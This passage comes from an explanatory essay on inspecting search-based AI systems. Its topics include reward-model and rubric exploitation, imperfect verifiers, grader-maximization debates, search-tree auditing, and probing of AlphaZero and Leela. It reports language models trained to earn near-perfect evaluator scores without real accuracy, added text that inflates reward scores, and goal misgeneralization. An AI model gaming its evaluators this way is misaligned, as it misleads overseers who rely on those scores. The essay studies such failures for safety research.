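The researchers then used an optimization procedure to find short additions that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The additions raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and they also raised its scores on problems that the procedure had not used. The larger Skywork model was much harder to manipulate, and Qwen's average score fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the minimum rule for combining steps, under which an addition that raises one step's score gains nothing if it lowers another's. This rule, which an inspector can read, seems to have limited the effect of errors in the unreadable network.

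In the last test, they trained a small language model to get high scores from the process reward models, without rewarding it for correct answers. The scores rose above 0.9 on difficult competition problems, while accuracy stayed below 4%. About 43% of the increase in score came from changes in style. The model trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. The one trained on Qwen's scores wrote very little, which left little to find fault with. Qwen had been robust to the added text but was not robust to this training. A model that small could probably solve few of these problems anyway, so the more telling result is that it reached near-perfect scores without getting better at maths.

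These scores came from training a model, not from search. In best-of-n search, the chance of returning a particular answer is at most n times the chance that the model writes it in a single attempt. If the model writes a particular misleading answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million runs. Training has no such limit, because it can make a very rare kind of answer the model's usual one.

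A search that selects at every step can raise the probability of a particular answer much more than best-of-n can with the same amount of generation. If the code keeps the best of 4 continuations at each of 10 steps, it can make an answer up to about a million (4¹⁰) times as likely as it would be without selection, while generating only 40 candidate steps. Step-by-step search can therefore find good answers with little compute, but it can just as easily find answers that exploit the evaluator.

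Tiwari and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues (2023) on reward models that score whole answers. As language models optimized those scores, the language models' real performance eventually declined, and a larger reward model delayed the decline without preventing it. Search can also do harm. Widening the beam search described earlier made a Llama model less accurate.

### When the criteria are written down

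A system can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a model that applies a written rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. A judging model decided whether each answer met the criteria in a rubric, and code added up the points. Three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions.

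With a weak judge, the score rose much faster than the stronger models' assessments justified. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic.

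Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that stronger judges did not solve. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics rewarded answers for including information and did not penalize these faults enough.

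This was again training, so the figures do not measure how far a search would exploit the same rubric. But an inspector can at least separate the two problems, which is not possible with a network that returns only a single number. Checking individual verdicts can reveal a judge that misapplies the rubric, and comparing the rubric with what people want from an answer can reveal a missing criterion.

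### Searching with an imperfect verifier

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how small evaluator errors build up during a search over text. It uses "process verifier" for any evaluator that scores partial answers. Real verifiers only approximate the ideal score, which is the average result across all the ways the language model might complete the answer.

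In one of their examples, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The goal is to produce all valid strings equally often. Plain sampling, where the model writes complete strings and the code throws away the invalid ones, does this perfectly. But only about one in 58 ten-letter strings is valid, and at 100 letters the method would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average to produce one valid string.

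A guided search is much faster. It chooses each letter with probability proportional to the model's probability times the verifier's score. A perfect verifier gives a score of 0 to any string with a c and equal scores to a and b, so the search is fast and correct.

Now suppose that the verifier overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%. The search then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time (1.1/2.1) instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two *a*'s, which would be hard to notice. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, nearly five times the normal variation. Every string is still valid, but the search now almost never produces the strings that should be typical. The verifier's error is 10% in both cases, but the excess of *a*'s relative to normal variation grows roughly with the square root of the length.

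In another example, the reward is the share of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the verifier's score is correct but one step late. At every step, both options get the same score because the score does not yet reflect the new digit. The guided search therefore produces the same output as the model would without the search. The score is informative about the previous digit, but a search that only moves forward can no longer change that digit.

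Rohatgi and colleagues' solution is a search called VGB, which can delete its latest step as well as add a new one. The weight on each possible new step is the model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the resulting text. The weight on deleting the latest step is the verifier's score for the current text. VGB is therefore more likely to enter a partial answer that the verifier overrates, but also more likely to step back from it, and in the long run the extra entries and exits cancel. Early in a long string in the first example, VGB steps back in 51.2% of its moves from a text ending in a, and in 48.8% of its moves from one ending in b.

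VGB provably gets as close to the correct distribution as desired if all the verifier's scores are within a fixed factor of the truth and the code can score complete answers exactly. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and the search may have to run several times before it stops at a complete answer. Without exact final scores, VGB cannot reach the correct distribution, but it still keeps errors from building up as answers get longer.

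The conditions matter to anyone relying on a tested verifier, because Rohatgi and colleagues showed that several weaker ones are not enough for any efficient algorithm to give a useful guarantee. One weaker condition is that the verifier's average error, relative to the true value, is small on text the model normally writes. A verifier can meet this condition and still make large errors on text the model rarely writes, which the search may have to pass through.

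In one experiment, a small language model trained to write balanced brackets had to continue strings unlike most of its training data. VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than the tested versions of best-of-n and guided sampling. In another, a small Qwen model wrote test cases for Python code. VGB's results had a more accurate spread of lengths than those of the forward-only method and were about as good in other respects. VGB generally needed more computation.

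Even a perfect verifier can mislead a search that keeps only the highest scores. Its scores can accurately forecast what the model will do next and still be a poor guide to what a search could find. Suppose every continuation of step X is worth 0.6, while one in ten continuations of step Y is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0.5. Y's average is 0.55, so a beam search that keeps one branch chooses X and never finds the best answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give a related example in which a method designed to sample answers gets higher rewards than one designed to maximize reward.

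### The dispute over maximizing a grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents that try to maximize the output of an evaluator, which Turner called a grader. Suppose an AI proposes plans for making diamonds, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. An AI that optimizes for high grades will search for plans that make diamonds, but also for plans whose output the grader overestimates. If the AI can consider every possible plan, the grader has to be accurate on all of them, including the most misleading. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an AI of comparable intelligence.

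Turner imagined two children, one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and one who cares about working hard. The first has a reason to fool his mother. The second may misjudge a plan, but he is not looking for plans that he will misjudge, and he has a reason to stop if he notices that a line of thought will lead him astray. In Turner's view, the second child's values do not have to be correct in every imaginable situation, because they guide his search for plans rather than being its target.

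Rohin Shah agreed that a planner can exploit a grader's errors, but doubted that the alternative avoids the problem, because someone still has to give the AI its values and that can go wrong in the same way. If developers mistakenly reward an AI for pictures of diamonds during training, it may come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them very effectively. Similarly, a child who is supposed to value hard work may instead value difficulty, and sign up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Shah also thought that a grader could use information beyond the finished plan, such as the reasoning behind it, and that a good grader would reject plans to search for the grader's errors.

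Turner replied that small flaws do much less damage to values than to a grader. A person who loses one of many habits connected with liking sweets still likes sweets, but one badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest grade. Shah accepted that minor flaws might be harmless, but he was thinking of larger ones, such as valuing clear quartz instead of diamonds. Turner suggested that they had resolved much of the disagreement and now differed mainly on how much harder one approach was than the other. Shah did not think they had resolved it, and he could not say which step of Turner's argument was wrong because he found the idea of an agent that maximizes a grader too loosely defined.

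The code of an external search selects the plans that score highest, so Turner's warning about searching through too many plans applies directly to it, even though his objection was to what an agent is trying to do and the code has no aims. Turner expected the danger to be small when an agent has only a few simple actions. KataGo chooses among at most a few hundred moves at a time, yet long sequences of these moves led it into positions that it badly misjudged. In those games, the opponent was searching for KataGo's errors, and KataGo's own search was too limited to find them in time.

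Shah's practical suggestions fit external search better than Turner's alternative does. Programmers can limit a search to plans like those the evaluator has seen, give the evaluator information about how the search produced a plan, and improve the evaluator whenever they strengthen the search. In Turner's alternative, the child who steers away from misleading thoughts has to reflect on his own thinking, which AlphaZero's search code cannot do. Turner also described values as many small influences spread through a network, with no single output that measures them. An AI built that way might be less likely to exploit its own evaluator, but an inspector would have no separate evaluator to test.

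## What people find when they read search trees

Wang and colleagues discovered KataGo's fault by training an opponent to beat it. A research group at Oregon State University had people look for an agent's faults more directly, by reading its search trees.

### An agent with readable predictions

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built with the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. In each 30-second round, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there. Each building then produces one soldier per round, which walks towards the enemy base and fights whatever it meets. The three kinds of soldier (marines, banelings and immortals) beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins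 by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

Programmers wrote the agent's search, which calls three learned components. The transition model predicts the state of the game one round later, given both players' purchases. The action ranker selects the purchases worth considering, and the value function estimates the chance of winning from each state at the end of a branch. Like MuZero, the agent plans inside a learned model, but a reviewer can read its states without a decoder because they are lists of quantities with fixed meanings, such as the health of each base and the number of marines in each quarter of a lane.

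The search looks two rounds ahead. It pairs 20 of the agent's purchases with 10 of the opponent's, then adds 15 combinations below each pair, for about 3,000 leaves. It assumes both sides play their best instead of averaging, so a single wrong leaf score can decide the move. One network does both the ranking and the scoring and divides its estimate among the ways the game could end. A reviewer can see, for example, that a high score consists mostly of an 88.8% chance of destroying the enemy's top base.

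### What the developers found

Three of the system's developers and two of the agent's designers spent about four hours reviewing 13 games that the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, because almost every purchase had a similar score. They learned more from decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and from decisions where the scores varied widely.

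Several predicted states were impossible. In one, a damaged base regained some health, although bases in this game can't heal. In another, the opponent had two immortals but no building that could produce them. The predicted number of marines in the bottom lane also changed when the players had bought things only in the top lane.

The reviewers found errors in the leaf scores too. In one line of play, the agent's bottom base had approximately no health left, so the agent had lost. The transition model predicted another round anyway, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from there. The search passed this score up the tree and ranked the line above an arguably better one. MuZero's search also continued past the end of games, but Lam and colleagues noted that their agent's code partly caused the error, since it could have treated the tiny remaining health as zero and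 stopped.

They then wrote a script to look for rising base health in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent predicted a rise, sometimes of more than 10%, shortly before it lost. They didn't run the script on games the agent won, so this result can't show that the error caused the losses.

Nobody knows how many flaws the five reviewers missed, because there was no complete list to compare with theirs. They had also built the system, so they started with much more knowledge of it than an outside inspector would.

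### How many known faults reviewers find

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment with the same game and type of agent, but with ten faults that the researchers already knew about. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. Everyone saw the same trees for two decisions. Participants were randomly assigned either to review the trees however they liked or to follow a procedure adapted from US Army debriefings. The procedure required them to describe what the agent did, why it did it, and what it should change, and to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

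| Average per participant | Structured review | Free review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Known faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Known faults found, predicted states only | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Known faults found, leaf scores only | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision of reports | 17.9% | 11.6% |

(Participants got part of the credit for locating a fault and part for describing it.)

The procedure almost tripled the share of faults found, but people using it still missed more than three quarters of them. The low precision is less informative, because repeated reports of the same fault lowered it, and a report of a real fault that wasn't on the list would lower it too.

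The task was in some ways easier than a real inspection. The trees showed only 5 of the 20 purchases, and Khanna and colleagues had chosen them so that every fault was visible. They had also exaggerated most of the faults, because people in trial runs rarely noticed some of them at their natural size. But the sessions lasted only about two hours, and nobody told the participants what counted as a fault. Experts with more time would probably find more.

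### Rules for every tree

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea behind the script for rising health into a general method for checking far more predictions than people can read. It adapted CHECKLIST, a method for testing language software. A tester writes a rule that the agent's predictions should obey, and software searches the trees for violations.

| Type of rule | What it checks | Example |
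|---|---|---|
| Static state | a single predicted state | no immortals without a building that makes them |
| Transition | the change from one state to the next | a base's health never rises |
| Symmetry | predictions for a state and its mirror image | swapping the two lanes swaps the predictions |

The software stores every state, purchase and win estimate in a database and turns each rule into a query. The mirrored states needed to check symmetry rules never came up in the search, so the researchers had to create them and run the agent's networks on them.

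They tried the method on one lost game, with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. About a quarter of the transitions (26,540) wrongly showed the enemy's top base gaining health, and 2,403 showed the same error for the agent's own top base. Another 6,311 predictions showed the opponent's base losing health when the agent owned no buildings and so had no soldiers to attack it. The search also contained 663 states with impossible immortals, but only two with impossible banelings. The developers suspected that the agent had seen too few immortals in training, since it rarely bought them.

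This agent won 80–90% of its games against other agents. Anyone who tested it only by its results would have concluded that it was strong, without learning that its model of the game broke a basic rule so often. Lam and colleagues did not directly compare a team that tested results with one that tested rules, so the study doesn't measure how much testing the rules adds.

The high win rate also suggests that many of the violations did little harm. A predicted rise in health affects the choice only if it changes which purchase ranks highest, so the number of violations alone doesn't show how many moves they changed. Engineers could test whether a violation changed a move by correcting the health in the predicted state, rerunning the value function and repeating the search's arithmetic.

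Writing rules was fairly easy. Seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but had never seen the game, wrote 126 rules after a half-hour tutorial. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described things that are usually true. The remaining 16 were wrong, so breaking one of them would not indicate a fault in the agent. Some rules surprised the researchers. One student wrote that if the agent's top base has no health, its chance of winning in that lane should be zero, and the agent's predictions broke this rule.

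Rules can catch only predictions that contradict the game or each other. If the value function gives both a state and its mirror image a 70% chance of winning, it passes the symmetry test even if the true chance is 30%. KataGo would probably have passed too, since a network that overrates a ring of stones on the left of the board is likely to overrate it on the right. A tester would have needed to suspect a problem with rings before writing a rule about them.

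### Which part failed

A tree can also help an inspector find out which component made a mistake. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a game of Tug of War that an agent lost. At one decision, the search compared two purchases that differed only by one marine. It estimated the agent's chance of winning at 98.7% with the extra marine and 0.5% without it.

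In the paper, an imaginary user reasonably guesses that the transition model is at fault, but the tree allows a more careful diagnosis. If the two purchases lead to very different predicted states, the transition model is probably wrong. If the predicted states are almost the same and only their win estimates differ, the error is probably in the leaf scores. The action ranker may also have kept the opponent's best reply in one branch and discarded it in the other. A network that chose purchases without a search would give the inspector only the two percentages.

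Even then, the inspector has to know something about the game to call the difference a mistake. One more marine could in principle save a base that was about to fall, but the imaginary user is suspicious because marines are the game's weakest unit.

Khanna and colleagues had to justify every fault they listed, and they used evidence beyond the score itself to judge a leaf score wrong. Some scores contradicted the rules, such as a predicted win after the agent's base had been destroyed. Others differed sharply from the scores of very similar states. Neither comparison would reveal that a state scored at 70% really offers a 50% chance of winning, an error that only playing the game out from that state would reveal.

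This check isn't possible with a defining evaluator, but comparing similar cases can still help. If replacing one comma in a condolence letter lowers its score from 0.81 to 0.2, a reader can reasonably suspect a fault.

### Summaries of large trees

Reading a tree of 300,000 nodes at one node per second would take more than 83 hours. At the same speed, one of KataGo's largest searches, with 10 million visits for a single move, would take almost four months. Someone has to summarize trees like these, and the inspector then has to trust the summary as well as the log. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) notes that a complete account of a complex decision is too long to understand, and that any simplification leaves out part of what happened.

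One solution is to have code answer specific questions about the whole tree. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) does this for a program that assigns passengers to minibuses. A dispatcher might ask whether a passenger will be picked up on time. The software translates the question into a logical formula, which here requires the estimated time to stay within the allowed limit in every state on every branch. It checks the formula against the tree and inserts the results into a prepared text, such as an average delay of 23 minutes and a missed deadline in about 10% of cases.

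The 82 people surveyed rated these explanations as clearer, more satisfying and more complete than a display of the search tree. Their understanding of the tree display did not noticeably improve as they saw more examples. However, the survey measured opinions of the explanations, not whether people could use them to find mistakes. The percentages in the explanations describe states in the search tree, and MCTS visits promising options more often, so being late in 10% of those states does not necessarily mean a 10% chance of being late.

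If a dispatcher asks about a bus that the search barely explored, the software runs more simulations for that option. These can show whether the option was good, but they played no part in the original decision. In the earlier example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, a search of eight simulations never tried move B. If the software simulated B afterwards and reported a low score, that would be a good reason to reject B, but the original search skipped B because of the prior.

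Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* that little of a search tree's content is easy to make human-readable. Their program therefore records additional information during the search, including the best and worst results still possible below each move. It can then report whether a move is proven by the rules to win in two turns or is only estimated to have a 54% chance of winning. The same distinction would help someone inspecting a program with a learned evaluator.

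Other researchers have language models write the explanations. An, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, using 620 questions about the minibus planner and an automatic measure of factual consistency. On its first attempt, Llama 3.1 scored 26% by itself and 68% when code first extracted the relevant evidence from the tree. The highest score for any version was 83%, counting the best of three attempts.

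Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, left out the logical formulas and had a newer Llama model explain the recorded statistics directly. They tested this on a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. Of 21 explanations, 15 passed all the checks for whether the text mentioned the necessary evidence. The paper's sample explanation gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another, and it leaves out one of the available moves without giving a reason. Some of its other figures are easy to verify. For moving left, it reports a total value of −265.91 over 363 visits, which matches the stated average of −0.733. But explanations save an inspector much less time if the inspector has to check every number against the log.

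Some language-model coding agents also produce solution trees with hundreds of nodes. The tool in *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) groups similar trees so that a reviewer can read one from each group. It can compare trees by shape, but two trees with the same shape may contain different mistakes.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) deals with agents that search the web instead of a tree. Their failed runs average between 24,000 and 118,000 tokens, depending on the model, and the auditor looks for the earliest decision that led to the failure. One of its methods splits the user's question into separate requirements, finds any that the evidence doesn't support, and traces each back to the point where the agent committed itself without checking. Three such audits run in parallel, all using the same language model with different instructions. If that model misunderstands a piece of evidence, all three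 may make the same mistake, much as the leaves of KataGo's search all overrated the ring.

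## Reading and editing the evaluator's weights

To find out why the position after the rook sacrifice scored 0.62, the engineers have to examine the network that computed the number.

In one respect, a value network should be easier to examine than a whole agent. It has a single output with a known role, so engineers can change something inside the network and see how that output changes. With an agent that only outputs actions, they would first have to work out which of its internal numbers, if any, represent a goal. But knowing the role of an output doesn't make the calculation behind it any simpler. A network that predicts who will win a chess game needs much of the same knowledge as one that chooses good moves.

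AlphaZero's evaluator shares a network with the policy prior. A position passes through 20 shared layers, and each output then has only a couple of small layers of its own. Engineers can identify the value output, but most of the weights behind it also help produce the prior, so changing those weights could affect both.

### Linear probes

Each shared layer of AlphaZero turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. A linear probe tests whether some known quantity, such as one side's lead in material, is easy to read from them. Researchers compute the quantity for many positions with ordinary code, record the activations for the same positions, and fit a weighted sum:

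prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are activations, and the w's and b belong to the probe. The network stays unchanged. If there were only three activations, 2, 0.5 and 1, a probe with weights 1.5, −2 and 0 and b = 0 would predict 3 − 1 + 0 = 2.

The probe has to be simple because the board already contains all the information. A powerful enough probe could compute the lead in material by itself, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. Researchers therefore compare the result with probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

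The measure of success is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. At an r² of 0.75, the typical error is still half the standard deviation of the quantity being predicted.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for the parts of the hand-written scoring formula in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. They also fitted probes for 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.

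AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself, but many human concepts were readable in its activations. Predictions of Stockfish's total score from these activations had an r² above 0.75 from about the tenth layer onward. Most concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. A second training run showed the same pattern.

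Other concepts remained hard to read, especially those about pawns. Stockfish's score for threats was easier to read in early layers than in late ones. The network may use information about threats in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to define. For most of the concepts tested, the probes' accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers probably compute things outside those concepts. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

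### How the concepts relate to the value

The figure of 0.75 describes how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score. It does not mean that human concepts account for three quarters of AlphaZero's value. To study the value, the researchers reversed the direction and predicted it from the concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are concept scores, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The engineers want this kind of description. For the rook sacrifice, the lost material might contribute −0.6, the safer king 0.6 and the more mobile pieces 0.72. The sum is 0.72, and tanh turns it into 0.62.

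When the formula contained only piece counts, their weights approached the values in chess textbooks after about 128,000 training steps. When it contained broader concepts, material and space mattered first, from about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, noticed a similar order without having seen these results. He compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material in complex positions, and McGrath and colleagues report that it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. The later version evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on its king.

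The paper reports how the weights changed, but its main text gives no figure for how closely the formula matches AlphaZero's values, so readers can't tell from it how much an explanation of the 0.62 leaves out. The researchers also fitted and tested the formula on positions from human games, so even a close match would not guarantee good predictions for unusual positions like the rings that defeated KataGo.

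A good probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. The probe may have found something else that usually occurs with the concept. The natural test is to change only the concept, but this is often impossible. For example, if a queen under attack is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the activations directly, but this may put the network in a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then be meaningless.

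Some findings may also apply to only one trained network. In four training runs, AlphaZero learned different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two networks gave one reply a prior of more than 85%, and the other two gave a different reply a prior of more than 85%. The networks' values may differ less than their priors, but engineers would have to check this after each retraining.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

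Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people had not defined in advance. From each search tree, they took the line AlphaZero preferred and some lines the search had rated worse. They then looked for a direction in the activations (a list of weights, like a probe's) along which the preferred line scored higher than the worse lines at every step. For things that a plan avoids, the preferred line had to score lower. Among the directions that met these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, so that it used few activations.

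External search helps an inspector because each tree supplies ready-made comparisons between the options the system chose and those it considered and rejected.

Most of the directions were not useful. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept only the concepts it could learn and apply to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games represented them at least as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

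Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
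| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was so small. They also note that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do that anyway.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers had trouble describing them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the enemy king and can later give up its queen. In another for the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

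The players therefore became somewhat better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without having a description of what it rewards. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles, and AlphaZero's moves depend on the prior and the search as well as the value.

### Ends, means and landmarks

Schut and colleagues assume that every chess plan has the same final goal, the best possible result, and that goals such as capturing a piece serve it. A value network combines the final goal and these intermediate goals in one number. A queen raises that number because it helps to win, but the weight that a regression gives to queens doesn't show whether they are a means to winning or a goal in themselves.

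In chess, engineers can use positions where material and result conflict to test whether a network gives points for a queen in itself or only because it helps win. Suppose White is a queen ahead but can't avoid stalemate, which is a draw. If the network scores the position near 0, it isn't giving points for the queen independently of the result. This test works because the rules define the result. If a network that scores condolence letters gives more points for using a first name, people may like first names in themselves, or first names may merely be common in letters from close friends. The network's code doesn't define a final result that could settle which explanation is right.

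Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

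Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated the value of each situation to guide the actor's training.

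Langosco and colleagues examined the critic with 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the specified reward was for the coin.

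The experiment supports part of the case for a separate evaluator. The researchers could expose the critic's mistake by changing one feature at a time and reading one number, without understanding any weights, though they first had to suspect that the coin and the wall mattered. In CoinRun, someone who read the critic correctly would still have predicted the wrong behaviour, because the critic did not choose the actions. An external search uses the evaluator's value to choose actions, so behaviour follows that value more closely, though a separately learned prior can still make the two differ. If a search had used this critic, it would probably have led the agent to the wall.

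More varied training reduces the problem. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that selects training levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best reward available and the reward the agent gets. In theory, an agent can misgeneralize in this way if it nearly maximizes its average reward, but not if it nearly minimizes its worst regret. In experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find such an agent.

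### Look-ahead inside a network built for search

One hope behind the proposal to hard-code the search was that the network would then have less need for its own. Search may also be too complicated for a network like AlphaZero's to do in one pass.

But AlphaZero's training also favors look-ahead within the network, because a network that computed a few moves ahead would predict both the search's visit counts and the results of games more accurately. McGrath and colleagues point to another reason for look-ahead. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the value network then has to predict how the exchange will end. Stockfish has code that searches further in such positions, so its scoring formula doesn't have to make that prediction.

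A probe could detect from AlphaZero's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. Another probe predicted Stockfish's score from the activations. In all 12 of the extreme cases where it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues tested more directly for look-ahead in a Leela Chess Zero network trained on records of searches by an earlier network. They ran it without search on 22,500 chess puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In each solution, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

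For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's choice changed a lot but the weaker network's output changed little. They then ran the network on the original position and replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. If this made the correct move much less likely, that square had held important information.

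The square where the third move would land was unusually important. In one layer, replacing that square's activations reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

The network passes information between squares through about 1.5 million numbers called attention weights. Zeroing only the weight that carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

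These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions. However, Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that favoured look-ahead, and they studied the policy output, not the value. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one sequence of moves, though this varied a lot between positions.

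Look-ahead alone doesn't make a network a mesa-optimizer, which would also rank the alternatives by its own objective. But Leela's network does some planning despite the external search. Neither study compared Leela with a similar network trained without search, so we don't know whether search reduced the amount of planning in the network. Researchers have also found planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, but those systems have no external search, so the findings don't show what effect it has.

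The search log an inspector reads may omit some of the lines that influence a move. A list of features such as king safety and mobility would also omit them.

### When the network overrides its own solution

Finding an algorithm inside a network doesn't guarantee the output will follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the same Leela network by reading out the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output was a wrong move. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. They still found the signs of look-ahead, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

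The correct move was usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet one. The researchers measured how much each layer's preferred moves improved factors such as king safety, and found that the late layers shifted towards safer play. To test whether this shift caused the mistakes, they adjusted the activations of one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

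Here, a description in human terms led to a change that made the network less cautious, as the researchers predicted. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously missed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers could not predict which of these puzzles it would fail.

The training signal did not cause the forgetting. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that supplies Leela's training targets gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output also gave the position after the correct move a better chance of winning than the position after the move its prior favored. An external search can use these values to correct the prior, and the full program did find the forgotten moves with enough simulations, though it needed more than it would have with a prior read from the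 second-to-last layer.

### Changing what a reward model rewards

In many reward models for text, the last step is simple enough to edit by hand. The network turns a question and an answer into a list of activations h, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The weights w form the reward head. Engineers can read all of them, but they don't know what each activation stands for.

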